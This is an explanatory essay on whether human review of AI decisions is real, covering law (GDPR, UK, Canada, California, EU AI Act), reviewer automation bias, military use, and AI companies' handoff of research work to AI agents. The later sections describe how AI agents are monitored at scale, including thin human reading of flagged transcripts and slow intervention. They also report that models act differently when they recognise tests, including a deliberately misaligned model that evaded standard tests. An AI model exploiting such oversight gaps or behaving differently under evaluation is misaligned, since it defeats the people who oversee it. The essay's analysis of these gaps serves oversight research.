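Reviewers do best when they have information the AI lacks. Suppose the benefits office's AI refuses every late claim, and a flood has closed the local post office for a week. A clerk who lives in the town can easily correct those refusals and has little reason to change any other decision. Similarly, contextual information helped Agarwal's radiologists, and readers in the London screening study could consult earlier mammograms that the software could not.

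Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) put this idea into a mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In the model, the benefit of giving a person an AI's advice is the value of what the advice adds to the person's own knowledge, minus the damage from using the advice badly. The benefit can be large if the person and the AI draw on separate evidence, particularly for rare conditions.

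For instance, suppose that a disease affects one patient in 1,000 and that a doctor should treat it only if it is more likely than not. The doctor's examination multiplies the odds of disease by 40, which still gives a probability of under 4%. The AI's reading of the laboratory tests is equally strong evidence and gives the same probability. Neither piece of evidence justifies treatment by itself. If the two are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,600 and raise the probability to about 62%.

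If the person and the AI draw on mostly the same evidence, the person will tend to count it twice, as in the example of the shadow. In that case, the model implies that the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone, and that cooperation is not useful at any stage in between. Even where cooperation helps, the AI eventually does better by itself if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. The model doesn't predict when that would happen, and people may well learn to use AI better.

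A reviewer's errors also need to differ from the machine's. For example, if an AI misses 10 cancers in 100, a radiologist misses 20, and their misses are independent, the radiologist will catch about eight of the AI's ten. If both miss the same faint tumours, the radiologist will catch none of the ten, despite being just as skilled. A reviewer's accuracy working alone is therefore a poor guide to *c*.

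There is little evidence for the common claim that humans are needed for unusual cases. The claim is plausible, since an AI learns from examples and may fail on something unlike them. But *Confirmation bias* mentions a 2021 experiment with unfamiliar examples in three difficult tasks, where people with an AI did no better than the AI alone. An unusual case may be just as unfamiliar to the person. The clerk can deal with the flood because they know about it, not because people are good at handling surprises in general.

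### Decisions with no answer key

Almost all of these experiments need an agreed right answer. A textbook or a panel of experts can supply one for a diagnosis, but not for the age at which breast screening should start. If an AI drafts "45" and the panel changes it to "50", no one can say whether the panel has corrected an error or introduced one, so *e*, *c* and *w* in the formula cannot be given values.

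Some of the errors in these studies may be disagreements about values. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were truthful, helped by a model that was right 90% of the time. With the final say, they were right only 76% of the time, and they wrongly rejected confident accusations of lying. They may have misjudged the evidence, but someone who thinks it is worse to call an honest person a liar than to believe a liar should reject some accusations that are probably true. Similarly, a bail judge may release a defendant despite a high predicted risk because the judge cares more about liberty, and an accuracy score can't distinguish that judge from one who is bad at predicting.

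Researchers can at least test whether people's decisions match their own priorities. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the recruiters' and bankers' choices were as responsive to their preferences when they used an AI as when they worked alone. This is more encouraging than the result of the farming trial, in which a coin flip settled most of the analysts' choices. Neither study can show whether the priorities were good.

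Most of the arguments for keeping value judgements with people don't depend on accuracy, so the experiments don't affect them. But doctors in the experiments gave up correct answers to questions in their own field when an AI's wrong answer seemed to have a source. This is a reason to worry about value judgements too, because a panel member weighing false alarms against deaths has no correct answer to defend and may be even easier to sway.

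## What makes a human decision real, in law and in practice?

Adding a clerk to an automated benefits decision can change the office's legal duties, even though it may not reduce errors. Some laws restrict a decision only if no person took part in it, and others require a person to make it. Applying either kind of law requires distinguishing a clerk who makes the decision from one who only clicks "approve".

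### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects, such as refusing a benefit, or similarly significant ones, such as refusing a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

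European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that an office cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever the software proposes. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber, which had dismissed drivers after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their part was much more than symbolic.

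In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a harder case, in which one company produced a score and another used it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

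The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, because the lender made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain it without knowing how it was calculated. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

The ruling concerned two companies, but similar reasoning could apply to an AI and a clerk in the same office. It sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove strong reliance, since a careful loan officer's judgement of the same debts will often match a good score. A lender could test its officers by giving them old files with altered scores. If their decisions changed whenever the score did, the score was determining the outcome.

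### The proposed reform of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the new text would list when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

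The second change probably matters more. If "necessary" means that nothing less intrusive would work, a bank whose staff can assess loans would struggle to show that it needs software to refuse them. Under the proposal, it could automate every refusal, and applicants would have to ask for human review afterwards. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this abandons a prohibition that has only limited exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities also want to keep the prohibition in principle.

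The member states' governments have looked for a compromise. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a text that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. But a recital would still allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could make it instead. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one. The compromise therefore keeps the principle but gives banks much of the practical freedom that the Commission proposed.

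The governments agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has a position too. That is expected in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report by the news site netzpolitik.org. Until the reform passes, the existing Article 22 applies.

### Rules in the UK, Canada and California

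The UK has already relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

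But the Act also allows most significant automated decisions, provided that the people affected are told about them, can respond to and contest them, and can get a person to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Because organisations can make most of these decisions automatically, they have less reason to pretend that a person was involved, which the Act also makes harder to do.

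Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, including when software only helps an official to decide. A department answers a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. At the lower two, where effects are small or likely to be reversible, software may decide alone. At the higher two, where effects are hard or impossible to reverse, people must intervene at specific points and a person must make the final decision. This is a sensible way to ration human attention, but the requirement for a final human decision sets no minimum time or amount of reading.

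In California, since January 2025, only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer may use AI in the process, but the AI may not refuse care. Software can still approve a scan, because the patient may be harmed if care is wrongly refused, whereas a mistaken approval costs the insurer money.

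### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how developers design high-risk systems. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system.

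Article 26 separately requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. According to Digital Policy Alert, EU governments adopted the amending law on 29 June 2026.

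McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is or how to comply. This is a little unfair given Article 26, but neither it nor Article 14 sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per person. Article 14 is mostly about what an overseer is able to do, so a system can meet it even if the overseer never reverses anything. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

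### How sign-off becomes nominal

Suppose the benefits office's AI drafts 200 decisions a day and one clerk has to approve them. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the clerk has 2.4 minutes for each draft, enough to read about 575 words at 240 words a minute. After reading a one-page draft, the clerk has no time to open the claimant's file, so they could notice a strange sentence in the draft but would not notice that a payslip was missing.

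In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors could reject the mismatches in batches. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." Patients later sued, alleging that this was not the individual review that California law required.

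Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. The software was a simple matching program, not modern AI. One second may be enough for a doctor to confirm that a mismatch is a billing error, which requires no medical judgement, but it isn't enough to decide a case that does.

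Human review can become nominal even when reviewers have more time. From 2014 Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. The reasons included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. These reasons suggest that many clerks weren't really checking, though a low override rate alone doesn't prove it, since an excellent system would rarely need correcting.

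Reviewers may also delegate the review to AI. McClune cites a 404 Media report that OpenAI fired several contractors hired to grade its models' answers for using AI to do the grading.

The laws would treat a clerk with 2.4 minutes per draft differently:

| Law | Would the clerk's approval count? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, if the clerk almost always relies on the AI's draft. The office would then need one of the exceptions |
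| UK Act of 2025 | Doubtful, but the office could usually continue if it offered the safeguards |
| Canada's directive, higher levels | Formally yes, if the clerk makes the final decision and the department has set the required intervention points |
| California's medical rule | Not for refusing care, unless the reviewer is a suitable licensed professional and considers the patient's history |
| EU AI Act | Article 14 doesn't settle this, but Article 26 will require the office to give the clerk authority, training and support |

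### The reviewer who takes the blame

If a clerk approves a wrongful refusal, the clerk's name is on the letter. In the 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish named this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A person with little real control over an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

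One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A light on their control panel suggested that an important valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. After years of automation, they had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions when the emergency forced them to do it.

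A reviewer in this position is sometimes at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when the car drove itself. Prosecutors did not charge the company. Blaming the driver was reasonable, but the people who designed the job also deserved blame, because few people could do it well for long.

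The crumple zone is a particular problem for the argument from responsibility, which requires that the person who answers for a decision was free to refuse it. A clerk with 2.4 minutes to decide is answerable on paper but is not free to refuse.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some demanded that human involvement be meaningful. His argument runs roughly as follows:

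1. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people usually can't do this reliably.
3. An agency can nevertheless point to its human reviewers to justify using a flawed algorithm.
4. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the developer can blame the reviewers.
5. The policies may therefore make people less safe than having no such policy.

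Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using one is appropriate at all and to present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

The experiments on human review mostly support the second step, except when reviewers have information the AI lacks. Whether the third step holds depends on the agency. Adding a reviewer doesn't legitimise a tool that would be acceptable without one, but an agency that answers every complaint about a bad tool with "a person checks it" is doing what Green describes. Applying his remedy to every AI use in the US government would be slow, but it seems manageable for the uses that agencies class as high-impact.

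In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend Green's criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. The phrase made sense for a remotely operated robot, which sends sensor information to a person and receives commands back. A loan decision has no such loop. The phrase also has a weaker sense, because someone "kept in the loop" by a colleague receives information but doesn't normally have to act on it. A company can use the phrase in this weaker sense while customers imagine that a person controls the decision.

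The law can give companies a reason to mention a human without saying what the human does. Wilson and colleagues point out that some of the GDPR's protections apply only to solely automated decisions, and that a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role.

*Humanwashing* doesn't measure how common the practice is, and Wilson and colleagues plan to study reviewers at work. Meanwhile, they suggest asking what effect the human is supposed to have and whether there is any evidence that they have it. The benefits office could answer by publishing how many drafts each clerk handles, how long they spend on them and how often they change the result.

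### When early screening is the real decision

A person can review every case they receive and still have no say over the cases that software has already screened out. *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision* (Strydom, 2026) gives the example of a New Zealand law firm whose AI answers enquiries. A caller lost their job 80 days ago, and employees generally have 90 days to raise a grievance. The AI applies the firm's criteria, concludes that the caller is "not a fit" and ends the enquiry. Ten days later the caller has probably lost the chance to raise a grievance, and no lawyer has seen the enquiry.

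When the AI turns a caller away, the result for the caller is the same as if a lawyer had done it. So the firm can't defend itself by saying that the AI only handles administration and that lawyers decide who has a case. SCHUFA's similar defence failed for a similar reason. Likewise, a manager who approves a shortlist of ten job applicants has made a real choice among the ten, but not between them and the 300 whose names the manager never saw.

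The firm could tell the AI to pass any case outside its role to a person, but Strydom points out that the AI would then decide when supervision begins. He recommends triggers that the AI doesn't control, such as any mention of a dismissal or a deadline, and having a person see every declined enquiry.

Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, sets a general rule for humanitarian aid that a system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. The software ranks households by need, while people set the weights for the ranking criteria and can veto the result. The AI Act classes software that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Nowak notes that the classification clearly covers a charity's own aid only when the charity acts for a public authority, but adopts the Act's duties regardless. The model has been trained only on an artificial population, so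 there is no evidence yet of how the arrangement works with real families.

Nowak's rule would help the benefits office a great deal. Suppose its AI would approve 160 of the day's 200 claims and refuse 40. If it can approve claims alone, the clerk needs to examine only the 40, with 12 minutes for each instead of 2.4. The office would make more mistaken payments because no one would check the approvals, so the rule treats wrongly refusing a claimant as worse than wrongly paying one. Most people would probably accept that for subsistence benefits.

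The rule is weaker when there isn't enough for everyone. If 10,000 households apply for aid, there is money for 2,000, and staff have time to read only the 3,000 files the software ranks highest, then 7,000 households get nothing without anyone having read their files, even though the software hasn't rejected them. For the rule to mean much here, the charity has to treat being ranked too low for review as a refusal, tell the household, and give it a way to challenge the ranking.

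### Do the remedies work?

One of the better-tested ways to keep reviewers from agreeing too quickly with an AI is to have them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that interrupt quick agreement, including one that asked people to decide first. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing an explanation, but people liked them least. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first may therefore help reviewers catch more errors but also lead them to overturn more correct answers, so it suits tasks where the AI is often wrong. Reviewers also need to work from the original file, because a person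 who has read only the AI's summary isn't judging independently.

Airport security has long used planted errors. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to test screeners and keep them alert. This helps because people tend to miss what they seldom see. In a laboratory version of baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. Later work found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, could reduce these misses.

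Planted errors also let the benefits office measure how well its clerks catch mistakes. If it plants 50 errors and the clerks catch 20, their catch rate is about 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. The office must remove all the planted errors before the letters go out. It should also count how many correct drafts the clerks wrongly change, or it will reward those who object to everything. Planted errors are less useful for value judgements, where there may be no error to find.

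Many organisations ask reviewers to explain themselves only when they disagree with the software, which makes agreeing easier. Requiring a written reason either way would remove that difference. The evidence for this is indirect. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they knew they would have to justify their performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But reviewers can copy the AI's reasons, as the analysts in the farming trial often did, or have another AI write some. A stricter rule would require reviewers to give a fact from the file that the AI's draft doesn't mention, or the best argument against the draft.

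Auditing rejections is the natural way to catch mistakes in early screening. Strydom argues that a sample should lean towards rejected cases, because a lawyer can still catch a bad acceptance, while nobody sees a bad rejection. If the charity checked a random 300 of its 7,000 unread files and found no mistakes, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% were wrong, but that could still be almost 70 households. An audit can also reveal discrimination.

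A programme in Togo used phone data to find poor households. Nowak reports that it missed 53% of the eligible households. Nobody could have calculated that figure by looking only at the households that received money. The same evaluation found that choosing households by area, the government's alternative, would have missed 55% to 67%. Without that comparison, a critic might have concluded that dropping the software would help.

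An audit estimates the error rate but identifies only the wronged people in its sample, so the charity would still need to fix the ranking and reopen similar cases. The law firm would also have to audit quickly, because finding the caller's case after the deadline would be of little use.

None of these remedies will do much if reviewers lack time or are afraid to refuse. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that extra time helped people move away from an AI's wrong suggestion, which supports giving reviewers longer on the cases where the AI is least certain. Experiments offer less evidence about authority, probably because laboratory volunteers have no supervisor to fear. The Polish clerks had one, and their formal power to change the profile made little difference. An employer could at least avoid setting targets for agreement with the AI, record what happens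 when someone refuses a draft, and let the reviewer stop the whole batch after finding a serious fault.

If a proper check takes ten minutes, however, 200 drafts need more than four full-time clerks instead of one. An office that can't afford them would do better to admit that software makes the decisions, meet the legal conditions for that, and spend its one clerk's time on refusals, audits and appeals. The health body can't use the same excuse for its screening guideline, because it makes that decision only once every few years and can give the panel months.

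## Will the boundary hold as AI improves?

The health body can give its panel months to deliberate because the delay does little harm. That delay becomes harder to defend as AI speeds up everything else. Suppose a guideline takes 45 weeks of searching, extracting and drafting, plus five weeks of panel deliberation. If AI cuts the 45 weeks to one, the whole job takes six weeks. Abolishing the panel would then save five-sixths of the time instead of a tenth, even though the panel takes no longer than before.

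### Why the human step becomes the bottleneck

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper by Gene Amdahl on the limits of faster computers. Let *h* be the share of the original time that the human steps took, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. The new time, as a share of the old, is

*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*.

If people do a tenth of the work (*h* = 0.1) and AI does the rest 45 times faster (*s* = 45), the job takes 0.12 of its original time, or six weeks instead of 50. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the job could be at most ten times faster (1/*h*) unless people did less of it.

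The pressure to remove people from a decision depends on how much the time saved matters. A screening guideline lasts for years, so publishing it five weeks sooner would help few women. Companies that develop the most capable AI models have much more to gain from speed. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, point out that these companies expect an early lead in using AI to build AI to grow into a lasting one. That expectation gives the companies a reason to cut even a week of human deliberation.

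Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck at the company as Claude wrote more of the code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they take effect. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the tool is useful, but it would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

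Anthropic has also reported that Claude spends around 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a person. Removing the wait could make a session up to five times faster, but it would not make the company five times faster, because a person can attend to one session while others wait.

### What AI companies have handed over

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research and development to AI agents. They distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it, and making the decisions, which have been delegated at different speeds.

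By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at once. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. These figures measure activity, and a day of an agent's effort may produce nothing useful.

Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026, but "leads" here means that it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues treat this rise as a sign that safety assessments and deployment decisions are passing to AI. In their more careful detailed account, they write that people still control consequential decisions to proceed or stop.

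Review has moved much further. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) each week as potentially harmful. AI then filters and summarises them, and people read about 50. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the agents must produce 50 to 100 million a week, of which people read at most about one in a million.

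People could not read all 50 million transcripts, which at ten minutes each would take more than 200,000 full-time readers. The 100,000 flagged ones would take only about 420, which a company of Anthropic's size could probably afford, so Anthropic is choosing to read only 50. That may be sensible if nearly all the flags are false alarms and the filter reliably finds the real cases. But Anthropic has not extensively tested the summarising and human-review steps, and Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers at any company. An audit of the discarded flags, like the charity's audit of unread files, would help, but even if it found nothing serious in 1,000 of them, almost 300 serious cases a week could still be missed.

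Human review can come too late to prevent harm even when it starts promptly. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but 2.5 hours passed before anyone stopped the run. A surge of flags would lengthen the delay. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would need almost two years to read 5,000, though a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

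Decisions have shifted to AI the least. People still set the main research directions, and senior staff still authorise steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as releasing a model. But agents increasingly choose the experiments. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

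Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. Models suggested a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, and another copy of Claude, which knew how each session ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choices. The best model's suggestion was judged better 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. A researcher could reasonably have asked such a model for a second opinion, but would often have done worse by always following it. Models have improved since these tests in early 2026.

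Better research judgement in AI would not by itself settle who should authorise a release. Whether to release depends partly on how much risk a company may impose on outsiders, and reasonable people disagree about this even when they agree on the test results.

### What companies promise to keep with people

The rules that companies publish for their models are mostly about how the model should behave, and much less about which decisions the company will give it. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Anthropic expects to let AI do more on its own as trust grows, but it considers giving AI irrevocable, high-stakes power a much more serious step, which it wants to avoid for now wherever possible.

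OpenAI's Model Spec includes the principle that humanity should control how people use AI and shape its behaviour. For long tasks, it calls for an agreed scope that covers when the model should pause for approval. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

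These rules would make it easier for people to take back a decision they had delegated to AI, but they do much less to stop a company from delegating it. A model could accept every correction and still approve the release of its successor, if its developer had told it to. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering requiring human approval of certain decisions as AI does more of its research, but, according to Pistillo and colleagues, it has not said which ones.

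| Commitment | Does it name a specific decision? | What can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Partly: it protects people's ability to oversee and correct the model | How public models behave in tests |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Not in general: each task's scope sets the points for approval | How public models behave in tests |
| Microsoft's draft code | Yes, shutdown | Very little yet, because in September Microsoft had not used the draft in training |
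| Anthropic's statement to investors | No | Nothing until Anthropic names the decisions |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Partly: senior officials must review certain weapons | The published policy, but little of how commanders apply it |
| US and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Yes, the decision to use them | Almost nothing, because the systems are secret |
| US and Chinese statements on AI, November 2026 | No | Nothing definite, because the accounts differ |

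Testing a model's behaviour has become harder because models increasingly recognise tests and act differently in them. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its developers did not intend.

Checking a company's own conduct requires access to the company. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. One of these, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

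Anthropic shared much more private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought they could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That public disagreement suggests that outside review can be more than a formality. But Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic redacted most of the decisive evidence in METR's separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, which would be a considerable improvement.

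Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of decisions that only people may authorise, perhaps including large training runs, deployments and any weakening of the monitoring of agents. Companies would also report each time an AI made one of those decisions anyway. The list would give evaluators something specific to look for, but it would not show whether the people approving the decisions had thought about them. To test that, the proposal also includes planting flawed recommendations.

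### Human judgement over the use of force

Armies have a stronger reason than companies to hurry, because people can die when a decision is slow. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, but senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, so some of the human judgement comes long before any attack.

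Governments negotiating over such weapons at the United Nations have drafted a similar requirement, for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that using agents based on language models to combine battlefield information in lethal operations cannot meet this requirement. Suppose a commander says that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks an agent to find out which. The agent decides what the request means, which cameras to check, which of any conflicting reports to rely on and when the evidence is strong enough to answer. If the commander then orders an attack on the other trucks, the agent's choices may do more than the order to determine who dies.

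One reply is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. Davidovic answers that the agent keeps changing its plan and drawing on new memories, so its designers' intentions may no longer explain what happens. Another reply is that people can supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic thinks supervisors would need a second AI to keep up, and that this AI would also have to interpret events.

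Commanders have always depended on analysts to tell them what is in a truck, so relying on someone else's interpretation doesn't by itself make their judgement empty. But a human analyst can also refuse, be questioned and answer for a mistake. Davidovic's case is therefore strongest where an agent replaces analysts instead of only speeding up their work. Davidovic found no public evidence that the battle-management product used as the main example runs on a language model, but the Defense Department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

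International promises are vaguer. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which at least specifies the decision. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Even if both governments meant it, the commander in Davidovic's example could count as "involved".

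### Loss of skill

A rule can keep a decision with people who are no longer good at making it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation removes the routine work that keeps operators in practice but leaves them the hardest cases.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

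The drop may not be entirely a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI or avoid it. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the periods, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI's help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate. Trials usually find that AI increases detection, so this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss would last.

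If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it while still doing almost half their examinations without AI, so occasional practice may not be enough to prevent it. A hospital could instead test doctors regularly on recorded examinations and retrain those whose detection rates fell. This is worth doing if doctors are kept to take over when the AI fails, because they need the skill to do that. Lost skill may not matter much if the AI is dependable and the doctor's job is to discuss treatment with the patient.

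Loss of skill at value judgements is harder to define. A screening panel that has approved AI drafts for ten years might no longer know how to argue about false alarms from scratch, but the colonoscopy study can't establish this because its evidence is about spotting growths.

### Should these rules lapse when AI proves reliable?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that any AI system that serves human purposes will always structurally require human judgement. An "anchor" is a point where outside information or human authority enters the system. Their argument begins with what a machine can learn from its own records. For example, a monitor that reads only a paper can't tell whether an article it cites exists, because the citation looks the same either way. Adding more monitors that read the same paper doesn't help.

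This shows that the monitor needs outside information, but a database search could supply it without a person. Li and colleagues accept this, and would automate routine checks once someone has validated them. They also prove that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will keep its goal for ever, and conclude that checks must continue while a system runs. People can't make that prediction for every program either, so the proof is no reason to prefer a human checker.

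Their formula for spacing checks even supports delegating more as AI improves. Suppose each step of a task is correct with probability *p*, given that the earlier steps were correct. A run of *L* steps is then entirely correct with probability *p* to the power *L*. If that probability must be at least *t*, the longest run allowed between checks is ln *t* / ln *p*, rounded down.

| Chance that each step is correct | Steps between checks if a run must be at least 50% likely to be correct | Steps between checks if it must be at least 95% likely |
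|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 1 |
| 99% | 68 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 51 |

The permanent part of Li and colleagues' claim is that people or institutions must keep the power to set and revise an AI system's goals, however well the system pursues them. For AI that serves human purposes, this is close to true by definition, because a system that chose its own purposes would no longer clearly be serving anyone else's. The claim also allows a great deal of delegation, because the health body could let an AI choose every screening age for decades and never use its power to revise the system's goals. Li and colleagues leave open whether the standard people set is legitimate.

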